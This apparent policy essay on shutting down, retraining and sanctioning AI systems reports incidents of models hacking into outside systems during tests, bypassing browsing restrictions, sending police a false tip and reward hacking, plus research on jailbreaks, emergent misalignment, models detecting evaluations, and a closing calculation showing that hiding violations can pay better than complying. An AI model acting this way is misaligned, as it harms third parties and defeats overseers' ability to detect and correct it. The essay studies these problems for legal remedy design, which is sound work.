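The people in charge of Cruise still faced consequences after its cars were stopped. The chief executive resigned within a month, and the company then dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its workforce, most of whom presumably had nothing to do with the video. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator. It also admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The suspension seems to have increased scrutiny of the company, though investigators also had an obvious human decision to pursue because of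 the dispute about the video.

### Italy's orders against chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has issued emergency orders barring the companies behind several chatbots from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot company can hardly serve users without processing their data, so the orders amounted to local shutdowns.

In February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of any real age check. On 30 March it acted against ChatGPT, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante then listed its conditions, including a clearer privacy notice, an age check, and ways for people to object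 to the use of their data or correct errors. OpenAI made enough changes to restore the service on 28 April.

The Garante took much longer to decide on penalties. It fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal. In 2025 it fined Replika's developer €5 million. The Garante had issued the emergency orders as precautions, before it had finished investigating the suspected breaches. The fines were sanctions, and it imposed them on the companies, not on any named manager.

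The third chatbot came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them, and found the answers completely inadequate. The company claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately, without setting an end date. Such an order is much harder to enforce against a company that rejects the authority's jurisdiction than against one that wants to return to the market.

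### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it cut off all its customers from both models.

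Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

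The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls had lasted eighteen days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials, so another developer could not have learned from the case how to avoid a similar order.

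The order was a precaution, judging by the reason given for it. Nobody accused Anthropic of breaking a rule, and the company said it knew of no harm from the jailbreak. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects another motive, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over safeguards on military uses of Claude. If the critic is right, the order punished the company for a political dispute, and the models' behaviour was a pretext. A public explanation from the government would have made the motive easier to judge.

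No individual faced a penalty. Customers lost access to the models for almost three weeks, and even after access returned, the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The order may also have influenced OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight, so it had good reason to agree. The restricted release did not limit OpenAI's own use of the models. The following month, one of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI.

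### What developers did to their own systems

The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype from research access. This resembles a shutdown order that preserves evidence, except that OpenAI imposed it on itself. The company had never intended to release the prototype, so it gave up some research but no sales. OpenAI did not mention a similar measure for GPT-5.6 Sol in its statement.

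OpenAI addressed its own safeguards as well as the prototype. It tightened the controls on its infrastructure, accepting slower research, and promised better monitoring of internal tests. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check what had happened, and OpenAI arranged for two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. An internal Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI therefore answered for the intrusion to Hugging Face, the victim, and to reviewers it had chosen, but its statement reports no penalty and names nobody responsible for the decision to run the test that way.

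OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests run in another company's environment. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's response. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It resumed them after adding a monitor that can block an attempt to escape and alert a human. It also paused some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and a few were still on hold at the end of August.

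Anthropic stopped the activity in which the models had caused trouble and left its public models running. In the tests, the models had been working without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and someone had left internet access open by mistake. The company blamed both its own operational security and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A court order withdrawing every Claude model would have stopped many deployments that did not have the operational security problem.

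In February 2026 Anthropic did something close to what a retraining order would require. It discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the work properly. It then corrected the exercises and resumed training from the earlier version, much as Lemley and Casey recommend for a robot that has learned bad behavior.

In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents from tests and internal use. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its browsing tool. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. Some of the websites involved belonged to government agencies, so it notified those agencies and briefed the White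 House.

In one of these incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been told to invent tasks for itself on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited several kinds of action, such as making purchases, but not submitting forms. The tip arrived on 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, and the police heard about it only when Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

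Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny adds that access will return once Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions, so Anthropic both sets the condition for restoring access and decides whether that condition is met.

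Self-imposed measures are quick, and the developer usually knows best which part of the system failed. But they are not sanctions, and the developer controls what others learn. After the July disclosures, a follow-up letter from U.S. Rep. Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs had covered and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. An authority with the power to suspend the tests could have demanded answers before allowing the tests to resume.

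### Powers to stop a system

Under Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, a national authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the Act can order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The order, which can be a sanction, must normally be carried out within fifteen working days at most. If the operator does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. Article 82 also lets the authority demand action, purely as a precaution, when a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

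Article 20 also requires providers of high-risk systems to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system, without waiting for an order, if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. In May 2026, however, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for many uses. The European Commission's power under Article 93 to restrict or recall general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

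The United States has no comparable statute, which helps explain why the government used export controls against Anthropic. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a review of advanced models, but Just Security criticised the administration for being unwilling to make it binding. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for developers and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A developer that refuses to cooperate has reason to fear the same treatment as Fable 5.

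Three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, would replace this arrangement with explicit powers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That liability would have applied to incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI has so far mostly decided for itself how to answer for what happened.

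Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would set a much higher standard. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is accurate, the June order would not have met that standard. A high standard protects developers and users from arbitrary orders, but a court may not see convincing proof of an imminent catastrophe until it is too late to prevent it.

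### The robot death penalty

A suspended system might return to use, whereas Lemley and Casey's "robot death penalty" is permanent. They would consider it when a robot is causing unjustified harm that nobody can stop, because nobody understands how the robot works or because the harm is inseparable from its programming. Destroying only the robot that hurt someone would be revenge, so the penalty has to cover every copy that runs the same code.

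Lemley and Casey think courts could probably order a robot shut down over its owner's objections, since they already order the killing of dogs that repeatedly attack people and can shut down unreasonably dangerous machines. They see the least difficulty when other robots can do the same job with different algorithms. If one model of delivery robot keeps hitting cyclists and its competitors do not, a city loses little by removing it. They compare such removals to natural selection, which improves a population by eliminating its worst members.

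Deciding whether to delete a system is difficult when it has learned to do something valuable that no other system can do, because its good and bad behaviour may come from the same source. Suppose a diagnostic system finds rare cancers that doctors miss because it gives unusual weight to faint signs, and for the same reason sends some healthy patients for dangerous operations. Engineers may be unable to prevent the unnecessary operations without losing the ability to find the rare cancers. Deleting the system would spare the healthy patients but leave some cancers undetected, so a court would have to compare how many patients each outcome would harm. It should also ask whether requiring a doctor to confirm each diagnosis would prevent most of the harm.

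Shutting down a system is less drastic if its weights are kept. Lemley and Casey note that, unlike a human execution, the robot death penalty might be reversible as long as a copy of the code survives. A permanent shutdown with one copy in secure storage would prevent nearly as much harm as deletion, unless somebody steals or secretly restarts the copy. OpenAI's treatment of its prototype shows that a developer can do this.

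Because a robot is worth money, its owner has a claim to due process (a fair procedure before the state takes property), whatever one thinks of the robot's own interests. Anthropic had no such procedure in June, when it received a letter without details and had to obey at once. Emergencies sometimes justify that. In *Calero-Toledo*, the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize the yacht before any hearing, partly because an owner who is warned can move a yacht. Copying a model is even easier. But the need for speed justifies only a temporary measure, and the owner should get a prompt hearing afterwards.

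People who own a copy have a separate claim. A court's power normally extends only to the parties in a case, and someone who bought a household robot is not a party to a lawsuit against its manufacturer. This limit is less clear for software. Lemley and Casey cite patent and copyright cases in which courts made companies send updates that removed unlawful features from devices customers already owned. They find such an order easier to defend if customers can refuse the update, but a right to refuse would defeat the purpose of the order if the robot is dangerous.

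Users of a model hosted on the company's computers are in a weaker position because they own nothing that a court could take. A hospital may depend on such a model as much as a family depends on its robot, but it usually has only a contract with the developer. A court could still give the hospital time to switch, as with a deletion order, if the delay would not be too dangerous.

### What a shutdown prevents

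A shutdown quickly incapacitates a hosted model. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for customers worldwide within about a day of receiving the letter. It could also repair the safeguards centrally, so every user had the new classifier as soon as the model came back.

A shutdown in one country is easier to evade. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using the work of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools to bypass internet blocks. The recovery may also have had other causes, such as programmers returning to their old methods, but the order did not keep everyone away from ChatGPT. It also gave OpenAI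 a reason to meet the Garante's conditions, which was probably more useful than blocking access.

An order against a model with downloadable weights can stop the developer's own service and future releases. It can also make the weights harder to find if the authority persuades websites to remove them. But it cannot recall copies people already have, and those people can ignore any safer version the developer publishes. DeepSeek had released the weights of its main models before the Garante acted, so Italians could still run them on their own computers. This hardly mattered for the Garante's purpose, because someone who runs the model at home sends no personal data to DeepSeek. If the concern had been that the model helped people write malicious software, the order would have achieved very little.

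Rival models can also undo the effect of a shutdown. Suppose 1,000 people a month use a model to attack computer systems. If the government shuts it down and 700 of them switch to an equally capable rival, 200 switch to a weaker model that works half as often, and 100 give up, the number of effective attackers falls only from 1,000 to 800. Lawful users also have to find a replacement. The Amazon jailbreak may have been an even weaker case for a shutdown, since Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model beyond the reach of the order, could do the same things.

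Whether competition weakens a shutdown depends on the source of the harm. Cruise's taxi behaved as it did after the collision because of a fault in Cruise's software, so passengers who switched to another company's taxis were not exposed to it. Competition made that shutdown less disruptive for the public without making it less effective. When people misuse an ability that many models share, they can switch to another model, so a shutdown is nearly useless unless the authority restricts all those models together. Mythos 5 falls between these cases. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so withdrawing it could deprive attackers of an ability they could not get elsewhere until a competitor catches up.

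## Experiments on whether retraining removes a behaviour

A retraining order, if it works, is a more attractive remedy than a shutdown because it should remove only the harmful part of what a system does. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that engineers can usually make a behaviour much rarer, but that some of it often returns when somebody trains the model further.

### What an order could require

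A court could order several kinds of change to a model, which differ in cost, speed and certainty. One is machine unlearning, a set of techniques meant to remove particular data, knowledge or abilities without retraining the model from scratch.

| Change | Cost and speed | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training again from the start without certain data | The slowest and most expensive | Removes the data's influence completely, but the behaviour may have other causes |
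| Further training against the behaviour | Much cheaper; recent experiments used up to 10,000 examples | Tests can show that the behaviour is rarer, but not that it has gone |
| Machine unlearning | Much cheaper than training again | Uncertain, and related knowledge may suffer |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Quick if the developer kept one, but loses later improvements | Good if the fault appeared after that version |
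| An outside filter | Days or weeks to build, plus a small cost for each request | Stops only what it detects and leaves the model as it was |

Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) compare ways of removing the effects of improperly used data in *AI Model Disgorgement*. For an existing ordinary model, only retraining from scratch is certain to remove them. They consider this unworkable for models with hundreds of billions of weights if the developer has to do it for every request. The new model may also behave differently enough to disrupt products that customers built on the old one. Achille and colleagues work for Amazon, which might itself be ordered to remove such effects, but few people would dispute that retraining a large model is expensive.

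A developer can prepare for an order by splitting the training data into parts, training a small model on each part and combining their answers. If a court later rejects some of the data, the developer discards or retrains only the small models that used it. In tests on image classifiers, removing data this way took as little as 0.3% of the computation needed for full retraining, but the combined system made more mistakes than a single model trained on everything. The method saves no computation if the unlawful data is spread across all the parts.

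Two other precautions also have drawbacks. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that each item has at most a negligible effect on the model, but the guarantee weakens for large groups of items. Developers can also train on synthetic imitations of the data, but a flower classifier trained this way was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the original photographs. A court can order any of these precautions for an existing model only if the developer retrains it from scratch.

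Removing data may not remove a behaviour. Achille and colleagues point out that a model can produce something similar to a deleted text because those words are the most likely answer. *SHRED* (2026) found a related problem with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that researchers often use to judge unlearning. The test comes with texts for the model to forget. In the cybersecurity part, only 46.1% of the correct answers shared even one longer keyword with those texts, and many of the matches were coincidences. A court that wants a dangerous ability removed should therefore name the ability as well as the data.

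Rollback and filters are the quickest options. Anthropic lost only three days of training when it rolled Mythos Preview back to an earlier version, and it had a new classifier for Fable 5 within eighteen days of the government's order. But rollback can't remove a fault that was there from the start, and a filter protects only the users whose requests pass through it.

### Unlearning and its side effects

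Unlearning looks successful on the usual tests. *SAUL* (2026) compared several methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and tuned each one until the model scored about 25% on WMDP, the score expected from guessing. The model kept different amounts of general knowledge depending on the method, and it lost the most under the one designed to resist relearning. This suggests that durable removal may sacrifice more general knowledge, though the methods also differed in other ways.

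*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) got a similar result on the same model without changing its weights, by altering its internal signals while it ran. The model's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its general knowledge score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. An order that relied on this technique would have to cover every deployment, because a copy running without it would behave as before.

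A test of general knowledge can miss damage to subjects close to the one being removed. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examined twelve unlearning methods on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. After one of the better-targeted methods, an 8-billion-weight model's perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous texts and about a hundredfold on related texts covering knowledge it was supposed to keep, but did not change on general text. Three other methods hardly altered the model. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) also found substantial losses in neighbouring knowledge that standard tests missed. If a court ordered a developer to remove knowledge about dangerous bacteria from a model, a medical student using it might get worse answers about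 ordinary infections while the developer truthfully reported no loss of general ability.

Researchers disagree about how often apparent forgetting is real. Many have found that removed knowledge returns after further training. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that some tests put so much new information into the model that they teach it the subject again. The paper also found that results vary widely between tasks, so the same tests can overstate or understate the removal's success. A court should therefore be wary of a single score from either side's expert.

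Keeping a model from learning something seems more reliable than removing it later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering the training data withstands later training better than unlearning does, although labelling so much data accurately is difficult. Filtering can also discard useful material because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with suppressing a subject during the original training. By its measure, the subject was then more than twice as hard to train into the model as after filtering alone or after later unlearning.

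*Pristine Models* (2026) found a similar advantage in image generators. When engineers isolated forbidden concepts during training, the model scored 0.63 for the quality of its permitted images, compared with 0.31 when one method was used to remove the concepts afterwards. But courts usually act after a model has caused harm, when concepts can be isolated during training only for its successor.

### Training a model out of bad behaviour

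In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to misbehave and then tried to correct them. In one experiment, models learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a false hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen option E. The team counted how often a model that answered correctly without the hint switched to the wrong answer when given the hint.

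For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3% after the training in cheating. The researchers then tried several corrections. One trained the model to imitate correct answers, and another rewarded it for giving them. A third, their own method PEARL, also trained it to recover from a bad answer it had already started.

| Correction | Cheating straight afterwards | After training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After training on 2,000 more examples of cheating |
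|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Rewarding correct answers | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

All three corrections made cheating rarer than it had been in the original model. The middle column is the most worrying for a court, because developers routinely train models further to improve them. Cheating roughly doubled there, even though nobody was trying to bring it back. The lowest figures are imprecise. The test had 200 questions, and the model answered only about 117 of them correctly without the hint, so a rate of 2% means two or three questions in each run.

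The same corrections gave different results on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. Rewarding correct answers did not reduce cheating unless the model had first practised imitating such answers. Without that practice, the cheating rate was 74.8%, slightly higher than before the correction. An unlearning method reduced cheating to 0.6%, but largely because the model stopped giving useful answers. It answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, compared with 42.9% before it was taught to cheat.

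A second experiment tested a broader fault called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure computer code can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time. Training it to imitate safe answers reduced the rate to 3.83%, and PEARL reduced it to 1.02%. Later training on unrelated reasoning problems made little difference this time. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.82% for the model that had imitated safe answers but was still below 2% for the one corrected with PEARL. The model corrected with PEARL scored 53.3% on an unrelated knowledge test, close to the original 55.2%.

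Correction may also work better than deletion when the fault comes from bad training examples. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) tested this on training data in which a quarter of the examples were harmful. Rewriting the harmful answers before training reduced misalignment more than removing them. Briefly training an already misaligned model on corrected examples also helped, without making it noticeably worse at its task. An order to delete the bad examples and retrain without them could therefore be less effective than an order to correct them.

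### Why passing a test is weak proof

A retrained model can pass a standard test and still misbehave in situations the test doesn't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Its harmful answers to the usual questions almost disappeared. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code, harmful answers were about ten times as common, though still rare at 0.41%. An examiner who used only the ordinary format would have missed most of the problem.

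The effect was larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in the training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model then gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. Few examiners would think to test a general assistant on fishing trips unless they had seen the training data.

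Even a test that covers the right situations can miss a rare fault. Suppose an examiner puts the debt collector's retrained model through 300 independent trial calls, and it never threatens anyone. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^300

If a retrained system completes about 300 trials without a failure, the examiner can rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A firm that makes 10,000 calls a day could still be threatening up to 100 debtors every day. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

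The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real calls. Three hundred slight variations on one conversation provide much less evidence than 300 different conversations. If the true rate were 0.41%, as in GPT-4o's code-like format, even an examiner who knew which format to use would see no failures in 300 trials about 29% of the time.

Models can often detect that they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave twelve models 746 records of conversations and agents' work, some from tests and some from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

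Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave better when they do. But they cite experiments in which researchers changed how safely a model behaved by altering its internal signals of being in a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model so often mentioned being in a test. A court would do better to use records of real calls as test material, and to keep checking a sample of calls after the system returns to work.

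### From a laboratory model to a deployed system

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what caused it and what to look for, whereas a court may know only that a system threatened a debtor. A planted fault may also be easier or harder to remove than one that developed over months of ordinary training, and these experiments don't show which. Most of them used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the different results for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B show how risky it is to generalise from one model to another.

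A deployed agent also includes more than its weights. The debt collector's agent might keep notes on earlier calls, including a threat that persuaded someone to pay. If the firm installs retrained weights but keeps the notes, the agent may read the old threat and repeat it. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents with memory, tools and access to stored documents, and concluded that tests of the model alone cannot establish that something is gone from the whole system, or that it will stay gone after an update. The examiner should therefore test the complete deployment, with the firm's own instructions and stored data.

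### Writing the order

Lemley and Casey see an advantage in giving orders to software, because once engineers have translated an order into code, the machine follows it every time, unlike people and companies. This is true of a speed limit programmed into a car but less true of a language model, because retraining only changes how likely different answers are.

Exact obedience can also be a problem, because people add sensible exceptions to rules and a machine may not. A driver knows that "don't cross the double yellow line" allows swerving around a child. Lemley and Casey give examples of how specific rules can misfire. A car ordered to avoid any risk to pedestrians might stay on crowded motorways. A program that predicts reoffending would overestimate the risk from women if ordered to ignore gender, because men reoffend more. If a court bans the use of race, the program may rely instead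 on the street where someone grew up.

Training can go wrong in the same way. In another of their examples, engineers taught a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned that leaving the circle was a quick way to reach the centre.

Because of these risks, Lemley and Casey prefer orders that name a result and give the company time to find its own method. The order must also go to someone who can carry it out, since the owner of a robot often has neither the skill nor the legal right to change its software. A court that allows a year for careful work may need to suspend the system or require a temporary filter to protect the public in the meantime.

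### Meta's housing advertisements

The nearest real example of a retraining order is probably a settlement that Meta reached with the US government in 2022. The government alleged that Facebook's algorithms discriminated in deciding who saw housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the company paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system that would reduce the disparities. The system adjusts the bids that decide which advertisement a user sees. It works more like an outside filter than retraining, but the drafting problem is the same.

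The settlement led to an unusually precise target. If men and women each make up half of the audience that could see an advertisement, but men receive 60% of the views, the variance is 10%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for sex in 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and for estimated race in 81.0% of them. The consulting firm Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, verified that Meta met its targets between May and August 2024.

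Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how a company could meet such a target without helping anyone. If an advertisement gets 600 views from men and 400 from women, Meta could remove the disparity by cutting the men's views to 400. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also criticises this "leveling down". Because the target counts views, not people, Meta could also meet it by showing the advertisement again to women who had already seen it.

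Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced the disparities, but it also made each person more expensive to reach, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers then divided the advertising budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. Meta had been free to choose its method and had chosen one that passed the cost on to advertisers. A court that leaves the method to the company should therefore also limit what the change may make worse.

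Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, although the government had to approve the choice. According to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse only repeated Meta's calculations on summary data that Meta supplied, had no privileged access to internal data and ran no test advertisements. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the court would settle any dispute about what information Meta had to provide, and that the court's oversight would last until June 2026. The deadline for the main targets came eighteen months after the settlement, which supports Lemley and Casey's warning about time.

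An order against the debt collector could avoid some of these weaknesses with terms such as these:

- The system may threaten debtors in no more than one in 10,000 calls, and the order defines a threat.
- It must still answer ordinary questions about debts about as accurately as before, so that the developer cannot pass by making it useless.
- An examiner whom the court appoints, and whom the company pays but cannot dismiss, tests the complete deployment with cases the developer has not seen.
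- The company repeats the tests after every change to the weights, instructions or stored notes.
- The system stays off the phones until it passes, and the examiner then checks a random sample of real calls for a year.

Courts have used such monitors before. American judges trying to reform prisons and school districts appointed special masters to supervise the work, and often issued more detailed orders as general ones failed. Lemley and Casey note that lawyers consider these injunctions among the most problematic, and doubt that judges should want to adjust algorithms the same way. Their caution is reasonable, but the alternative is to trust the company's own tests. A monitor with technical training could at least change the test cases without asking the judge to redesign the product.

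### Retraining or shutdown?

Retraining is the better remedy when the fault is specific enough to test for, the system does valuable work that others can't easily replace, and an occasional failure would be tolerable. A customer service agent that sometimes quotes the wrong refund policy meets these conditions. The diagnostic system that finds rare cancers might meet them too, if a doctor checks its recommendations while engineers work on it. The court can also combine the two remedies by suspending a system until it passes a test for the fault.

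Shutdown is better when nobody can say what to test, when the harm is inseparable from what makes the system useful, when repeated corrections have failed, or when a single failure would be disastrous. To show with 95% confidence that a system would cause a catastrophe no more than once in a million uses, an examiner would need about three million trials without a failure, and every trial would have to closely resemble real use.

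## What a model learns from being sanctioned

An order to switch off the debt collector's model, unlike an order to retrain it, leaves its weights unchanged. The model can't notice that it is switched off, whereas the Austrian dog that spent a year in a cage could at least notice the cage. If the court lifts the order after a month, the same model resumes making calls, and nothing in it records the month.

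### How a sanction reaches a model

A sanction can change how a model behaves by four main routes:

- The developer can build a penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually does more of whatever scored well. If threatening a debtor earns a negative reward, threats become rarer.
- The developer can retrain the model after an incident, usually on examples of better behaviour.
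- The developer can train several candidate models and release one that did not misbehave in testing. No candidate learns anything from this, but the public gets a different model. Lemley and Casey float a harsher version, in which the law would shut down the worst 10% of robots in a category every year.
- Later models can pick up text about the sanction, because developers train them on news reports, court judgments and online arguments.

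A model learns nothing from a shutdown that feeds into none of these, however long it lasts, though the developer may learn a lot. An agent that only reads about a sanction during a task will usually start its next task without that information.

### Is punishing a machine the same as fixing it?

Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of robotics, argued in 2013 that punishing a person who misbehaves is essentially the same as fixing a machine that does. In a passage that Lemley and Casey quote, he calls punishing "a clumsy, external way of modifying the utility function", which is whatever an agent uses to score outcomes.

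A penalty in training is almost literally a repair. It is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, as it would in any repair. The model does not have to suffer or understand that it did wrong for this to work.

A penalty is a clumsy way to correct a model. An engineer fixing a fault diagnoses it first and checks the result, but a penalty indicates only that something about an episode was bad. After a penalty for threatening a debtor, a model might learn never to threaten anyone, never to use the word "arrest", or never to make threats on calls that somebody reviews. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a related problem: when AI agents collude, it is extraordinarily difficult to tell which weights or training episodes were responsible.

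How much this matters depends on how models generalise. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a model is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and showed that new situations can then be constructed in which it will probably avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) finds the assumption implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The example seems right, but it is less reassuring about a model penalised only on reviewed calls, because that model has had a reason to treat reviewed and unreviewed calls differently.

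Asaro's claim also leaves out the threat of a sanction, which a person takes into account before acting. DeBardeleben argues that an update to a model comes only after the act. A training penalty can prevent later violations even if the model foresees nothing, but it then repairs the model rather than deterring it in the ordinary sense.

Correcting a program also differs from threatening it when the program has many copies. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) asks whether the law should treat one copy or all copies as the offender if such programs ever become legal persons. An engineer hardly needs to answer this, because she can send the corrected weights to every copy, but a threat has to target what each copy is trying to preserve.

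### Penalties that teach concealment

Suppose a violation is worth 10 to a model in training. A monitor catches half of all violations, and each one it catches costs the model 40. On average, a violation yields

10 − (50% × 40) = −10

Complying yields 0, so the model should learn to comply. Now suppose it can hide the violation at a cost of 1, and that hiding cuts the chance of detection to 10%. The average becomes

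10 − 1 − (10% × 40) = +5

Hiding the violation now earns more reward than complying. The model can learn to hide violations without planning to, because if it happens to hide one early in training, the reward makes hiding more common.

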